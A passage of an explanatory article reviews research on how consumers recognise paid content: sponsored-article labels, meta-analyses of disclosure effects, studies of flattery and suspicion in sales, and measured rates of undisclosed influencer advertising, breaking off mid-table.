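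"Sponsored" is clearer than "brand voice", but people disagree about what it means. MarketingProfs' *How consumers feel about sponsored content* describes a Contently survey that asked 542 US internet users about the label "sponsored content". 48% thought an advertiser had paid for the article and influenced it, and 13% thought the sponsor had written it. Another 20% thought the site had written the article and the sponsor's money had made it possible, while 18% thought the advertiser had paid only for its name to appear. So 38% did not think the sponsor had shaped the text. Their answers were reasonable, because publishers use the word for several arrangements and a reader can't tell from the label which one applies.

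Chris Jay Hoofnagle and Eduard Meleshinsky tested how people interpret a disclosure label by showing 598 of them a simulated blog with three articles. One article promoted diet pills and was labeled "Sponsored Report" in type much like the rest of the page. MarketingProfs' *How consumers perceive native advertising* reports that 27% thought journalists had written this article, and MediaPost's *Consumers duped by native ads* reports that 29% did not know who had written it, so at most 44% could have answered correctly.

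A label that names the payer can fail even when people look at it. In 2018 Facebook added a line to political ads identifying who had paid for them. Binford and colleagues tracked the eyes of 120 people looking at such ads under three labeling conditions. People looked at the new line, but it did not improve their understanding of who had paid.

Symbols need even more explanation than words. Some European broadcasters mark product placement with the letters "PP". In one of the film studies that Boerman and van Reijmersdal reviewed, the logo activated persuasion knowledge only when viewers had also received training about the logo or information about product placement. A bigger label, the FTC-style remedy, would not have helped viewers who saw the logo but didn't know what it stood for.

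People can also read a label correctly and trust the content more because of it. Companies sometimes give television stations ready-made news segments, known as video news releases. In another study from the same review, such a segment was labeled "Video provided by" followed by the company's name. Viewers who remembered the label knew where the video came from, but not why a company might give it away. They found the story more credible than viewers who did not remember the label, apparently because they were relieved that the company had supplied the material for free.

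### Connecting the label with the content

Readers fail at this step when they mistake a label with a logo for a separate banner ad. The 18% in Contently's survey who thought the advertiser had bought only a mention of its name also failed at it. They recognized that the advertiser had paid for something, but not that it had paid for the article.

Television labels often don't say which products they cover. "This program contains product placement" could refer to a car, a phone or a box of cereal, and viewers have to work out which, as they sometimes can. In the study of the police series, viewers who looked at a label at the start also looked more at the brands that appeared later. That helps them find the advertising, but it also gives the brands extra attention.

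Online, a link and the advertisement it leads to may be on different sites. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examines native ads on news websites that send readers to an outside page made to look like an article. The news site may put "sponsored" beside the link, but the reader mostly reads the second page, where the only disclaimer may be in small print at the bottom. She has to remember the first label and apply it to a page that looks like journalism.

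Designers can use background shading to show which ads a label covers. In their laboratory study, FTC staff changed the shading and borders around ads or groups of ads, as well as the labels' wording, size and color. They usually tested these changes together, so the study does not show how much of the overall improvement in recognition came from the shading.

### How much labels help on average

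*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled the available experiments on labels. It drew on 61 papers, which covered 57 separate data sets and contained 473 effect sizes, or standardized estimates of how much a label changed some response. All the studies compared labeled content with the same kind of content without a label, so the meta-analysis leaves out Wojdynski and Evans, who labeled every version of their ad.

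Labels modestly increased both recognition of advertising (r = .255) and understanding of its intent (r = .257). The correlation r would be 0 if labels made no difference and 1 if they completely determined the result. Suppose half the people in a study saw an ad with a label and half saw it without one. If 50% of all participants recognized it as an ad, a correlation of .255 would mean that about 63% recognized it with the label and 37% without. If only 10% recognized it, which is closer to the results for sponsored news articles, the same correlation would mean about 18% with the label and 2% without.

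Individual results varied far more than chance would produce, so a particular label can't be expected to have the average effect. Eisend and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger or smaller effects.

| Comparison | Outcome | Correlation with the label | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label includes the word "advertising", or not | Recognition | .418 against .204 | 22 and 28 |
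| Label mentions persuasive intent, or not | Understanding of intent | .449 against .203 | 6 and 57 |
| Everyone in the sample was aware of the label, or not | Recognition | .396 against .209 | 11 and 39 |
| Adults, or children and adolescents | Recognition | .300 against .019 | 40 and 10 |

The word "advertising" roughly doubled the correlation between labels and recognition. This is the best-supported result in the table, because it rests on many estimates and agrees with experiments that compared wordings directly. Naming the brand did not significantly increase recognition, though it helped people remember the brand.

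The result for persuasive intent needs more caution. One label studied, for an online game made to promote a brand, states that the game contains advertising "to influence you". A participant who has just read this can agree that the game was meant to influence her without thinking about it. Only six estimates support the higher figure, and some of the understanding measured may be little more than memory of the label's wording.

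Researchers did not assign awareness of the label. People who remember a label were probably paying more attention in general, so they might have recognized more ads even without one. Still, a label that nobody notices probably won't help many people, and Eisend and colleagues reasonably advise regulators to specify how labels should attract attention.

For children and adolescents, labels had almost no effect on recognition, but the increase in their understanding of intent was not significantly different from that of adults (.192 against .271). This is odd if people must recognize an advertisement before understanding its purpose. Children may have grasped that somebody wanted them to like a product without classifying the content as advertising, or the pattern may be misleading because there were few studies. Eisend and colleagues conclude that labels inform minors less well than adults.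 The recognition results support this conclusion, but the results for understanding make it less certain.

### From recognition to a lower opinion of the brand

The last step is using the label to judge the content. On average, labels slightly lowered people's attitude toward the brand (r = −.108) and had no significant effect on what they intended to do, such as buy the product. To find out how labels affect attitude, Eisend and colleagues built a path model, a set of equations that divides the relationship between two variables among the routes that might connect them. Their model runs from the label through recognition and understanding of intent to resistance and credibility, and ends with brand recall and brand attitude. Each path's coefficient is the expected change in one variable, in standard deviations, when the variable before it rises by one standard deviation.

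A disclosure label affects understanding both directly and through recognition. The direct path has a coefficient of .182. The indirect effect is .075, the product of the label's effect on recognition (.255) and recognition's effect on understanding (.294). Together they give a total effect of .257.

In the model, recognizing an ad raises brand recall (total effect .363) but has no statistically significant effect on brand attitude (total effect −.023). Understanding the ad's intent lowers brand attitude (total effect −.326) and has no significant effect on recall. Someone who recognizes an ad without understanding its intent would therefore remember the brand better and think no worse of it.

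The −.023 is small because several effects nearly cancel. Recognition improves memory for the brand, and people tend to like brands they remember. It also increases resistance and understanding, both of which lower brand attitude. Without the route through understanding, the published coefficients give recognition a slightly positive effect of about .07. On these figures, if the woman had realized that the heat pump article was an ad but never wondered what the manufacturer wanted, she might have liked the brand a little more.

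The model cannot show that understanding causes people to think less of a brand, because experimenters randomly assigned only the labels, not recognition or understanding. People who already disliked a brand may have been quicker to suspect its motives, which would produce the same negative correlation. Some measures of understanding also include questions about suspicion of ulterior motives, which makes the finding partly circular.

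Pooling is also a problem because the correlations come from different sets of studies. The link between labels and recognition is based on 50 estimates from 3,443 people, while the link between recognition and understanding is based on four estimates from 689 people. The model combines these correlations as if the same people had answered all the questions about one kind of content. But some participants watched films, while others played games or read blogs, and understanding may matter more in some of these settings than in others.

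The model fits the data well, but this is weak support because a model that uses 19 paths to reproduce 21 correlations could hardly fit badly. A model with some of the arrows reversed could also fit equally well. To test the causal claim, researchers would need to change people's understanding of intent while keeping their recognition the same. One experiment in Boerman and van Reijmersdal's review came close. Some viewers of a television program read that the information came from Samsung, while others read that Samsung was trying to influence them and that the view was therefore one-sided. The blunter label had no overall effect on brand attitude or on whether viewers accepted the claims about the product.

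Disclosing payment openly can even help the persuader. Another experiment in the review compared disclosure statements on a blog about a camera. Readers found the blogger most credible after an explicit statement that the manufacturer had paid, and least credible after only a hint of compensation. The hint gave readers a reason to be suspicious but no facts to confirm or dismiss the suspicion.

### Labels before and after the content

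The timing of a label also affects how people respond to it. Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013), in *Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?*, ran three experiments with subtle product placements, which raised brand recall and improved brand attitudes. In the first experiment, participants who were told to avoid being influenced corrected for both effects.

In the other two experiments, a label replaced the instructions. One label read "This show contains scenes with paid product placement" and appeared for three seconds. When it came before the content, participants corrected only their recall, and they liked the brand as much as people who had seen the placement without a label. When it came afterwards, they corrected both their recall and their attitude toward the brand.

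People can correct their recall of a brand without forgetting it. Campbell and colleagues asked participants to list the brands that came to mind in a product category, so a participant who knew why she was thinking of a brand could leave it out. Attitude is harder to correct in advance. A viewer who reads a warning before a pleasant scene may not connect her good mood with the brand, whereas a label after the scene gives her a specific experience to reconsider.

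Eisend and colleagues found the same pattern in their pooled data, although earlier studies of timing had contradicted one another. Labels shown after the content lowered brand attitude much more than other labels did (−.348 against −.048), and also credibility (−.423 against −.014). But they did not significantly improve understanding of intent (.278 against .254, with only five estimates for the late labels). These labels may work more by making people feel deceived than by explaining the advertiser's purpose. Late labels are also fresh in participants' minds when they answer the questionnaire, an advantage that would fade if weeks passed before a purchase.

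Outside the laboratory, most people who leave an article halfway would never see a label at the end, even though they would have read half an advertisement. A label in the middle reaches more of them, and it also did best in Wojdynski and Evans's experiments. Publishers could easily use more than one label, though this would make the advertisement harder to mistake for an article.

### What the rules require

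As of 2026, rules in the United States and the European Union require that people be able to tell paid content from other content, but leave much of the design to publishers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from paying for editorial content that promotes a product unless the text, images or sounds make the payment clear to consumers. Under a separate EU directive, broadcasters must identify product placement at the start and end of a program and after each advertising break. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to mark advertisements clearly and identify the advertiser.

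In the United States, the FTC expects disclosures to be clear and prominent. For native advertising, it recommends terms such as "advertisement" and "paid advertisement" and advises against "promoted" because readers may think the publisher is endorsing the product. Broadcasters must also disclose when they air something in return for money or anything else of value.

The experiments support the preference for plain words well. They give less support to the FTC's advice to put the label at the top, because the fewest readers looked there. That advice is still defensible, because readers should be able to find out that an article is an advertisement before they spend time on it. None of these rules can ensure that readers know what the label's words mean.

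Many advertisers do not follow disclosure rules. Papadogiannakis and colleagues collected 186,000 ad addresses from news websites over five months and found more than 10,000 cases in which an ad led to what they call a problematic advertorial. About one in three of the news sites carried such ads. The pages often had disclaimers in small type, hard-to-read colors or places where few people would look, and the disclaimers tended to use more difficult language than the surrounding text. Sensitive subjects, such as health products, accounted for 44% of the advertorials. The researchers searched for pages with signs of deception, so these results do not describe sponsored articles that newspapers publish themselves.

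Even a large platform can label ads inconsistently. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that content labeled "Ad" in the app was sometimes labeled "Sponsored" on desktop, and vice versa. Since experiments have found that a label's wording affects recognition, the same person might recognize an ad on one device and miss it on another.

Wrong labels may be worse than unclear ones. In the 2026 experiment with faces, when a label contradicted a face's true origin, viewers' responses matched the label more closely than the truth. People who trust labels that much could also assume that nobody paid for unlabeled content. Labeling most advertisements better might then make the unlabeled ones more convincing, though that experiment did not test this.

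## Cues other than labels that make people suspect persuasion

When a paid message has no label, or readers overlook the label, they can recognize that the message is paid only from other cues, such as what the speaker says, what she stands to gain, or how the message fits its surroundings. Much of what researchers know about these cues comes from studies of shops, where customers know that the staff want to sell them things but don't always think about it.

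### A compliment before or after the sale

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, proposed that whether people who know about sales motives suspect one depends on how readily the motive comes to mind (its accessibility) and how much mental capacity they can spare.

The researchers varied the accessibility of an ulterior motive by changing when a salesperson flattered the customer. Such a motive comes to mind easily when the compliment precedes the purchase, because it might help close the sale, but a compliment after the purchase has no such obvious use. They varied mental capacity by comparing targets, who were busy dealing with the salesperson, with observers, who only watched.

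When the motive was easy to think of, both targets and observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When it was harder to think of, busy targets were less likely to use it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did.

Further experiments tested whether accessibility and capacity were responsible. Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)* describes how the researchers used priming, exposing people to an idea beforehand so that it comes to mind more easily. Busy targets became more suspicious when a task unrelated to shopping primed the idea of persuasion motives. Even observers with attention to spare could fail to suspect anything when the task primed unrelated ideas instead. Reminding people of persuasion tactics in general did not have the same effect as reminding them of motives.

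Busy buyers often trust a salesperson because people judge others in two stages. They automatically form a first impression, for example that the salesperson seems nice, and then make an effort to correct it for circumstances such as a commission. A buyer who has to choose, answer questions and keep an eye on the price often stops at the first impression, while an onlooker has time to correct it. Buyers can also correct it if the motive is obvious enough. *Persuasion and attitude change* lists what makes a motive accessible: the person's expectations, how strongly she associates the situation with it, and how often and how recently she has thought of it. For most people, all of these make a motive to persuade easier to think of at a used car lot than at a coffee counter.

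Mental load may not fully explain the difference between buyers and onlookers, because only buyers are hearing something pleasant about themselves. PsyPost's *The price of envy* describes other experiments in which people's gut reactions to seeing someone else flattered were equally negative whether the flattery seemed sincere or they had good reason to think it insincere. Comparing themselves with the flattered person made them envious. Some of the onlookers' apparent insight in Campbell and Kirmani's experiments could therefore have been annoyance. But envy cannot explain why priming made buyers more suspicious, since they received the compliment whether or not they were primed.

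The woman who read about heat pumps was like the busy buyer, because she was trying to work out whether a new system would suit her house. A friend reading over her shoulder might have wondered sooner why one brand came out so well.

### Familiar tactics

People can become suspicious of a tactic simply because they have met it often. *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007), by Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke, examines reactions to flattery. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes part of this work, in which 102 students bought sunglasses at a kiosk in a student union building. Clerks told some students before the purchase that the sunglasses suited them, told others this after the purchase, and only chatted with the rest. Buyers distrusted the flattering clerks even when the compliment came too late to affect the sale.

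Main (2004), in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, found that the setting affected how people responded to flattery. People who read about an imaginary purchase gave some weight to when the compliment came, but still reacted more harshly to later compliments than the timing warranted. Actual shoppers paid even less attention to timing and reacted simply to whether they were flattered. In another field experiment, customers heard a negative evaluation before the flattery, which might have made the clerk seem more candid, but they responded only slightly better.

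These shoppers were presumably busy, but their distrust can be consistent with Campbell and Kirmani's trusting buyers because the two lines of research made different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared buyers with onlookers, while Main and her coauthors compared buyers who received a compliment with buyers who did not. A flattered buyer can be less suspicious than an onlooker and still more suspicious than a buyer who wasn't flattered. Suspicion may also take less effort once a tactic has become a cliché. Main, Dahl and Darke argue that distrust can arise automatically as well as through deliberation. Salespeople also start with little goodwill. In a 2003 survey that Chan cites, only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in them.

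### Messages that do not fit

A message can also arouse suspicion by looking out of place. In a 2020 study, Germelmann and colleagues examined ads placed in media on an unrelated subject, such as a computer printer ad in a car magazine. Advertisers do this to attract attention. Participants expressed skepticism without prompting, and did so more strongly after the researchers explained the manipulative intent. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* cites earlier research that found a similar reaction to ads that attract interest with something unrelated to the product or don't name the sponsor until late.

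A message can fit poorly in tone or pace as well as in subject. *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide* compared positive and negative claims and reports in its discussion that the negative ones triggered far more persuasion knowledge and skepticism. The researchers, who had expected otherwise, suggest that people pay more attention to bad news and so think harder about why somebody is telling them. Herbst, Finkel and colleagues (2012) considered the rapid disclaimers at the end of commercials, which can make listeners think the advertiser is hiding something. They proposed that this would not hurt a brand people already trust, so trust may keep a cue from having any effect.

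Native advertising is designed to avoid most of these cues, and it usually praises instead of attacking. A reader who relies on poor fit to recognize it will catch only careless advertisers.

### An obvious gain for the speaker

People are more suspicious of an advertisement when the party vouching for a product also sells it. In the first experiment of *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, 129 students looked at a magazine advertisement for a camera called Calan. The advertisement cited a test in which consumers rated Calan's pictures above those of its rivals. The researchers varied whether the magazine *Consumer Reports* or Calan itself had run the test, and whether the advertisement named the rivals or referred only to "the leading brand".

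Before seeing an advertisement, some students listed their hopes, to focus them on gains, and others listed their duties, to focus them on avoiding losses. Afterwards, all the students wrote down whatever had come to mind, and coders counted the thoughts that showed suspicion of the company's motives or doubt about its claims.

| Test cited in the advertisement | Suspicious thoughts per person, after listing hopes | Suspicious thoughts per person, after listing duties |
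|---|---|---|
| By *Consumer Reports*, rivals named | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| By *Consumer Reports*, against "the leading brand" | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| By Calan, against "the leading brand" | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The vague comparison was enough to make the students who had listed their duties suspicious, whereas the hopeful students became suspicious only in response to the company's own test. Both groups wrote down roughly the same number of thoughts, so the students who had listed their duties seem to have looked for different things rather than thought harder.

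Even with the least subtle version, in which the seller cited its own test, only about a fifth of the thoughts the students wrote down were about persuasion, although they knew they were looking at an advertisement. As in the FTC staff's study, some people may have been suspicious without mentioning it. If they weren't, even an obvious conflict of interest leaves many people unconcerned.

*Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (Main, Guo and White, 2019) reports a field experiment that varied the speaker's interest more directly. A man at a table offered chocolate to passersby, introducing himself to some as a consultant for the company that made it and to others as a student research assistant. In a pretest with other participants, changing his employer was enough to change what people thought he was doing. They rated the likelihood that he was trying to sell something at 5.48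 out of 7 when he worked for the company and 3.41 when he was a researcher.

But of the 84 people who stopped at the table, it changed behavior only among those who had worked as salesclerks. They stayed for an average of 3.69 minutes with the researcher and 2.83 minutes with the company man. Those who had never worked in sales stayed for just over three minutes with either.

### Having been deceived before

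People also carry suspicion over from earlier encounters. Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, reports experiments by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which a deceptive advertisement made people distrust later ones from both the same company and others. The effect was still present 24 hours later. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that even without a lie, a product that fell short of people's expectations could make them distrust unrelated products and companies too.

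Having been deceived before doesn't help people much in judging whether the next advertisement is honest. People also learn from deception only when they discover it, so covert persuasion that succeeds gives them no reason to be more careful. Clumsy attempts make them wary of everyone.

### How people learn the cues

Children have to learn both that advertising exists and what it is for. In a 1999 review of research on children as consumers, Deborah Roedder John found that most can tell commercials from television programs by about the age of five, and usually come to understand that commercials are meant to persuade at seven or eight. Knowledge of particular tactics takes longer. In a 1994 study of students in grades six to eight, Boush, Friestad and Rose found that the students' beliefs about advertisers' tactics became more like those of adults. Their skepticism was already high in the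 youngest grade, before they knew much about how advertising worked, and did not rise.

That distrust does not help much with disguised advertising. In tests published in 2016, the Stanford History Education Group, which studies how students evaluate sources, showed 203 middle school students the home page of the online magazine Slate and asked whether particular items were advertisements, and why. More than three quarters correctly classified an ordinary ad and a news story, but more than 80% took a native ad labeled "sponsored content" for news. Some mentioned those words in their explanation and still called it a news story. In the group's later test of 3,446 high school students, published in 2019, two thirds could not tell the news stories from the ads on Slate's home page.

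Adults can also miss covert advertising, although labels help them more than they help minors. In Amazeen and Wojdynski's experiment, fewer than one adult in ten recognized the banking article as advertising when no question pointed to it. The students who quoted the label had read it without understanding it, and the usual cues of an ad, such as a price or a picture of a product, were missing.

*Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* points out that adults' persuasion knowledge keeps developing as marketers introduce new tactics, so marketers in effect teach the public about persuasion. In *How Marketer Actions Influence Persuasion Knowledge*, Eisend and Tarrahi (2022) tested how well this works by relating advertising spending to persuasion knowledge in 162 data sets from 140 papers. Persuasion knowledge rose with spending up to a point, then fell.

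The rise makes sense if people learn from practice, but the fall is harder to explain. People surrounded by advertising may stop examining it, or heavy spending may go into formats that are harder to learn from. The analysis also compares separate studies, whose participants and questions may have varied with spending. It measures marketing activity by how much companies spend, not by how openly they advertise. If people learn one format at a time, seeing more banner ads would not help them recognize a sponsored article.

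### Suspicion of sincere sellers

A person who suspects everyone will catch every covert persuader, so it matters how often people suspect someone who has no motive. Main, Dahl and Darke call this excessive distrust the "sinister attribution error", and their main example is the buyers who distrusted a compliment after they had paid.

A clerk who flatters a customer after the sale may still have a motive, such as hoping that she will come back or that she won't return the sunglasses. Buyers who distrusted the compliment may have thought further ahead about the clerk's interests than the researchers did. The studies provide better evidence that people responded similarly whether the motive was stronger or weaker.

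Main and colleagues looked for people who do distinguish between compliments made before a purchase and those made after it. In their second experiment, 161 students imagined buying sunglasses from a clerk who complimented them at one of these two times. They then rated, out of 7, how willing they would be to deal with the clerk again. Before the story, the researchers asked a third of the students who had worked in sales to list things they used to do at work, and another third to list things they did when shopping.

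| Participants | Compliment after the purchase | Compliment before the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Never worked in sales | 3.53 | 3.57 |
| Worked in sales, listed nothing | 4.37 | 3.51 |
| Worked in sales, listed selling activities | 4.12 | 3.14 |
| Worked in sales, listed shopping activities | 3.43 | 3.56 |

Former sales staff marked the clerk down only for the compliment that could help the sale, while people without that experience marked the clerk down for both compliments. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because people who take sales jobs may differ from others to begin with. Those participants had the same experience as the other former sales staff and were randomly assigned the list they wrote, yet thinking of themselves as shoppers was enough to make them rate both clerks alike. Each group had only around 20 people.

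When the researchers asked whether the clerk had been trying to influence the purchase, ratings were clearly higher when the compliment came before the purchase (5.59) than when it came after (4.13), though even the lower rating was slightly above the middle of the scale. Answers did not differ significantly between people who had worked in sales and people who had not. Those without sales experience apparently could see that the timing mattered once somebody asked, but they didn't treat the clerk any differently because of it.

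The team suggests that former sales staff do better because they see the situation from the clerk's side. In a larger online experiment with 756 people, it tested a shop sign that invited customers to imagine an employee's day. People who had never worked in sales again rated the two clerks almost equally without the sign, but with it they preferred the clerk who gave the compliment after the sale (4.92 against 4.29). The sign's effect on them did not differ significantly from its effect on former sales staff, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

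In a final experiment, participants had five dollars to spend. Those without sales experience spent more when a flyer carried a similar message ($2.96 against $2.35), though the difference was again just short of significance. Main and colleagues regard this as a more accurate response to a clerk who was not pushing anything. But the shop also benefits from the extra spending, so a message that makes customers less suspicious can itself be a form of persuasion, and a dishonest shop could use the same message.

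Some people are more prone than others to suspect persuasion. *Lay Theories of Manipulation* (Khon, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies of people's beliefs about how easily persuaders can manipulate them. People with a strong drive to make sense of their surroundings tended to see persuasion both where it existed and where it did not. By contrast, people who were good at making sense of things made fewer such errors and held more accurate beliefs.

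The ability to recognize persuasion and the eagerness to suspect it both affect two rates. The hit rate is the share of people who report persuasion when it is present, and the false alarm rate is the share who report it when it is absent. The same rates can describe one reader's judgments of many articles. Suppose she reads 100 articles, 20 of which companies paid for. She suspects 6 of the paid articles and 8 of the other 80, so her hit rate is 30% and her false alarm rate is 10%. Then she hears that her newspaper is full of hidden advertising, and both rates rise by 20 percentage points. She now suspects 10 of the paid articles and 24 of the unpaid ones. The gap between the rates is still 20 points, but her suspicions are right 29% of the time, down from 43%.

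A useful cue raises suspicion of manipulative messages more than suspicion of other messages. The students who had listed their duties became suspicious of an advertisement that made a vague comparison with "the leading brand", but not of one that named its rivals. A memory of earlier deception, or a general dislike of salespeople, is more likely to make people more suspicious of both kinds of message.

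### A persuader who gives no cue

An adviser can try to persuade a listener without giving any of the usual cues. She may be patient and helpful, with no visible interest in the listener's decision and no apparent employer or commission. She avoids familiar tactics such as compliments, deadlines and mentions of another interested customer. Her advice fits the conversation because the listener asked for it, and she neither attacks rivals nor hurries past the drawbacks. As far as the listener knows, she has never misled anyone. The listener is busy with her own problem, and there is usually no onlooker with attention to spare who might notice the attempt.

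In Main and colleagues' last experiment, a clerk stood behind a table of priced goods and asked customers whether they were looking for anything in particular. Customers rated how much she was trying to influence their purchases at 1.97 out of 7, although she was clearly there to sell. The low rating was fair, because she was doing little to influence anyone. But she could have quietly recommended the items with the highest margin without changing her manner or her helpful question.

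## Influencer marketing and undisclosed endorsements

Social media influencers give audiences almost no cue that they are trying to persuade them. They build an audience by posting about their lives or interests, and companies pay some of them to recommend products. Suppose a woman with a failing boiler has spent two years watching a man film the restoration of his old house. In one video, he shows his new heat pump and says how warm the bedrooms are. He does not mention that the manufacturer gave him the pump and paid him a fee.

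A newspaper's sponsored articles come from different writers than its news, so a careful reader might learn to tell them apart. An influencer's paid and unpaid videos can have the same voice, kitchen and jokes, so even followers who know the ordinary videos may not recognize the ads. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) points out in *Public want influencer ads to be clearly labelled, new research shows* that social media also has no clear ad breaks. Platforms often show people posts by creators they have never seen before, which makes it harder to judge at a glance whether a post is an ad, because viewers don't know what those creators' ordinary posts look like.

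Followers may also feel that they know the influencer, a one-sided emotional bond that psychologists call a parasocial relationship. Han and Balabanis (2023), in *Meta-analysis of social media influencer impact*, trace the idea to a 1956 paper by Horton and Wohl. The bond grows with frequent exposure and a sense of shared values, and followers who feel it strongly are more likely to trust the influencer's recommendations. In the terms of the persuasion knowledge model, such a follower has plenty of agent knowledge about the influencer, much of it probably accurate, but doesn't know about the influencer's contract to promote the product.

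Such contracts can shape the post in detail. *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?* (Ershov, He and Seiler, 2025) describes sample contracts that list the hashtags, phrases and links an influencer must include. Marketing guides also encourage companies to tell influencers what to avoid, such as negative language or competitors' names. The lack of criticism might make a viewer suspicious, but people who simply love a product often don't criticize it either.

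### What influencers must disclose and how many do

In the United States, influencers fall under the same FTC advertising rules as traditional media. The FTC issued guidance applying these rules to social media in December 2015, and in 2017 it sent reminders to 90 prominent influencers and marketers. In its 2019 guidance, it asked influencers to put a tag such as "#ad" or "#sponsored" at the beginning of the post. Enforcement has been mild. As of early 2025, according to Ershov and colleagues, the FTC had fined no influencers and only one brand, the tea and skincare company Teami, which paid $1 million.

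EU law requires influencers to disclose any promotion that earns them money or other benefits, so a free product counts even without a fee. In a sweep published in 2024, the European Commission and national authorities checked the posts of 576 influencers. ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities* reports that 97% of them posted commercial content and 20% systematically disclosed it. Only 34% of the profiles showed the disclosure immediately, without requiring a click on "read more" or scrolling. And 38% of the influencers did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", but chose vaguer wording like "collaboration" or a thank-you to the brand.

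The 20% is the share of influencers who systematically disclosed their ads. The share of ads with a disclosure could be much higher, because someone who disclosed nine ads out of ten would not be included in the 20%. The ASA counts ads instead. Its *influencer ad disclosure report* cites an earlier finding that 65% of the ads on 122 British Instagram accounts were not clearly disclosed in 2021. The Media Leader reports an improvement of 22 percentage points by the 2024 check, which would mean that about 57% of ads were clearly disclosed.

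That improvement is hard to interpret because the two checks differed. The ASA explains in *Influencer Ad Disclosure on Social Media* that the second check added TikTok and used an AI system to search more than 50,000 pieces of content, and experts then reviewed a sample. The accounts included influencers whom the ASA had flagged in 2021 as well as a random selection. The flagged influencers may disclose less than others out of habit, or more because they expect another check. According to its *Travel Influencer Disclosure Snapshot Report*, the ASA examined travel ads again in November 2025 because their disclosure was poor in 2024.

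Checks in 2026 continued to find missing disclosures. Zádori (2026) reports in *Ránéztek a hatóságok az influenszerek körmére, több hiányosságot is felfedeztek* that Hungarian influencers disclosed promotions more often than before, but the authorities still found shortcomings. Romania's consumer authority joined 20 others in an international sweep that spring and found irregularities among the ten influencers it examined, according to Curierul Național's *ANPC* (2026). In September, Norway's consumer authority stepped up its search for influencers who use seemingly random everyday moments to sell their own products without disclosing the advertising. The maximum fine is 25 million kroner, according to Hella's *Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* (2026).

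### How researchers find hidden ads

Researchers counting undisclosed ads rarely have access to the contracts. Some posts contain proof of payment, such as an affiliate link, which earns the poster a commission when somebody buys through it. Ershov and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis by Mathur and colleagues in which 93.0% of YouTube posts and 95.4% of Pinterest posts with affiliate links had no disclosure. This is strong evidence about affiliate links, but many influencers receive a flat fee, which leaves no such trace in the post.

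Ershov and colleagues looked for signs of undisclosed sponsorship in the language of posts. They collected every Twitter post from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned one of 268 brands. About 773,000 posts carried a disclosure such as "#ad", and 100.7 million did not. They then trained a computer program to distinguish paid posts from unpaid ones.

The researchers used disclosed ads as examples of paid posts, assuming that hidden ads use the same language. As examples of unpaid posts, they used undisclosed posts that contained a typical conversational phrase, such as "last night" or "feel like", and none of the phrases most typical of disclosed ads, such as "use code" or "limited edition". They deleted these phrases before training, so the program had to rely on the rest of the text.

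On examples held back from training, the program correctly identified 89.2% of the paid posts and wrongly flagged 8.2% of the unpaid ones. It then flagged 24% of the remaining undisclosed posts. Some of those must have been false alarms, so Ershov and colleagues corrected the figure using the known error rates. If *s* is the true share of paid posts, the program should flag 0.892*s* + 0.082(1 − *s*) of all posts. Setting this equal to 0.24 gives an *s* of just under 20%. After adding back the unpaid training examples, they estimated that 18.8% of all undisclosed posts were hidden ads. That is about 19 million hidden ads, compared with 773,000 disclosed ones, so an estimated 96% of paid posts were undisclosed.

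The weak point of the estimate is the 8.2% false alarm rate, which Ershov and colleagues measured on posts they had selected for sounding conversational. Real fans may sound more commercial, since a person who passes on a discount code or enters a brand's competition writes much like a paid influencer. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of unpaid posts, the same calculation would put hidden ads at about 6% of the undisclosed posts it classified, and if it wrongly flagged 24%, the estimate would be zero.

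The broad conclusion is more robust than this suggests because undisclosed posts are so numerous. Even with the 20% false alarm rate, about 88% of paid posts would lack a disclosure. If only one undisclosed post in a hundred were paid, hidden ads would still outnumber disclosed ones. Ershov and colleagues estimated the undisclosed share at 82% using a version of the program deliberately biased toward finding fewer hidden ads, and at 97% using a version trained on ChatGPT's judgments.

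Stricter rules made little difference. The average brand left 98% of its paid posts undisclosed in 2014 and 94% in 2021. When the FTC asked for disclosure tags at the beginning of posts, only nine of 268 brands clearly moved theirs there.

Ershov and colleagues also removed the tags from disclosed posts and asked active Twitter users to classify them. Without the tags, 34% of respondents failed to identify the posts as sponsored. The success rate of about two thirds is higher than the rates for native articles, but people who guess on a two-way question are right about half the time. If everyone who didn't know had guessed evenly, only about a third of respondents would have recognized the ads. The writers of these posts had also been willing to disclose the payment, and their posts may have sounded more like advertising than hidden ads do.

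### What the tags do

Tags on influencers' posts vary in clarity, as labels on articles do. Pergelova and Hachey (2023), in *#Sponsored*, review an experiment by Evans and colleagues that compared posts marked "paid ad", "sponsored" or "sp" (short for "sponsored") with posts that had no tag. People recognized the advertising more often, and remembered the disclosure better, with "paid ad" than with any of the others. Influencers who use an abbreviation may feel they have met their duty to disclose, but followers may learn very little from it.

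Boerman (2020) tested Instagram's own "paid partnership" label with 192 people, who saw a post promoting a dress. The label helped people recognize the post as advertising, even though it appears at the top, where readers of news articles tend to overlook labels. In an earlier experiment, Boerman and colleagues added a disclosure to celebrities' product endorsements on Facebook. The disclosure also helped people recognize the posts as advertising, and this recognition made them more critical and distrustful of what they had read.

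Other experiments found no such reaction, or a favorable one. *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 1,531 effect sizes from 251 papers. It covers many influences on followers, including how informative a post is and how well the influencer suits the brand. The results relevant to disclosure are below. If a 95% interval includes zero, the average effect could be zero.

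| Relationship | Average correlation | 95% interval | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
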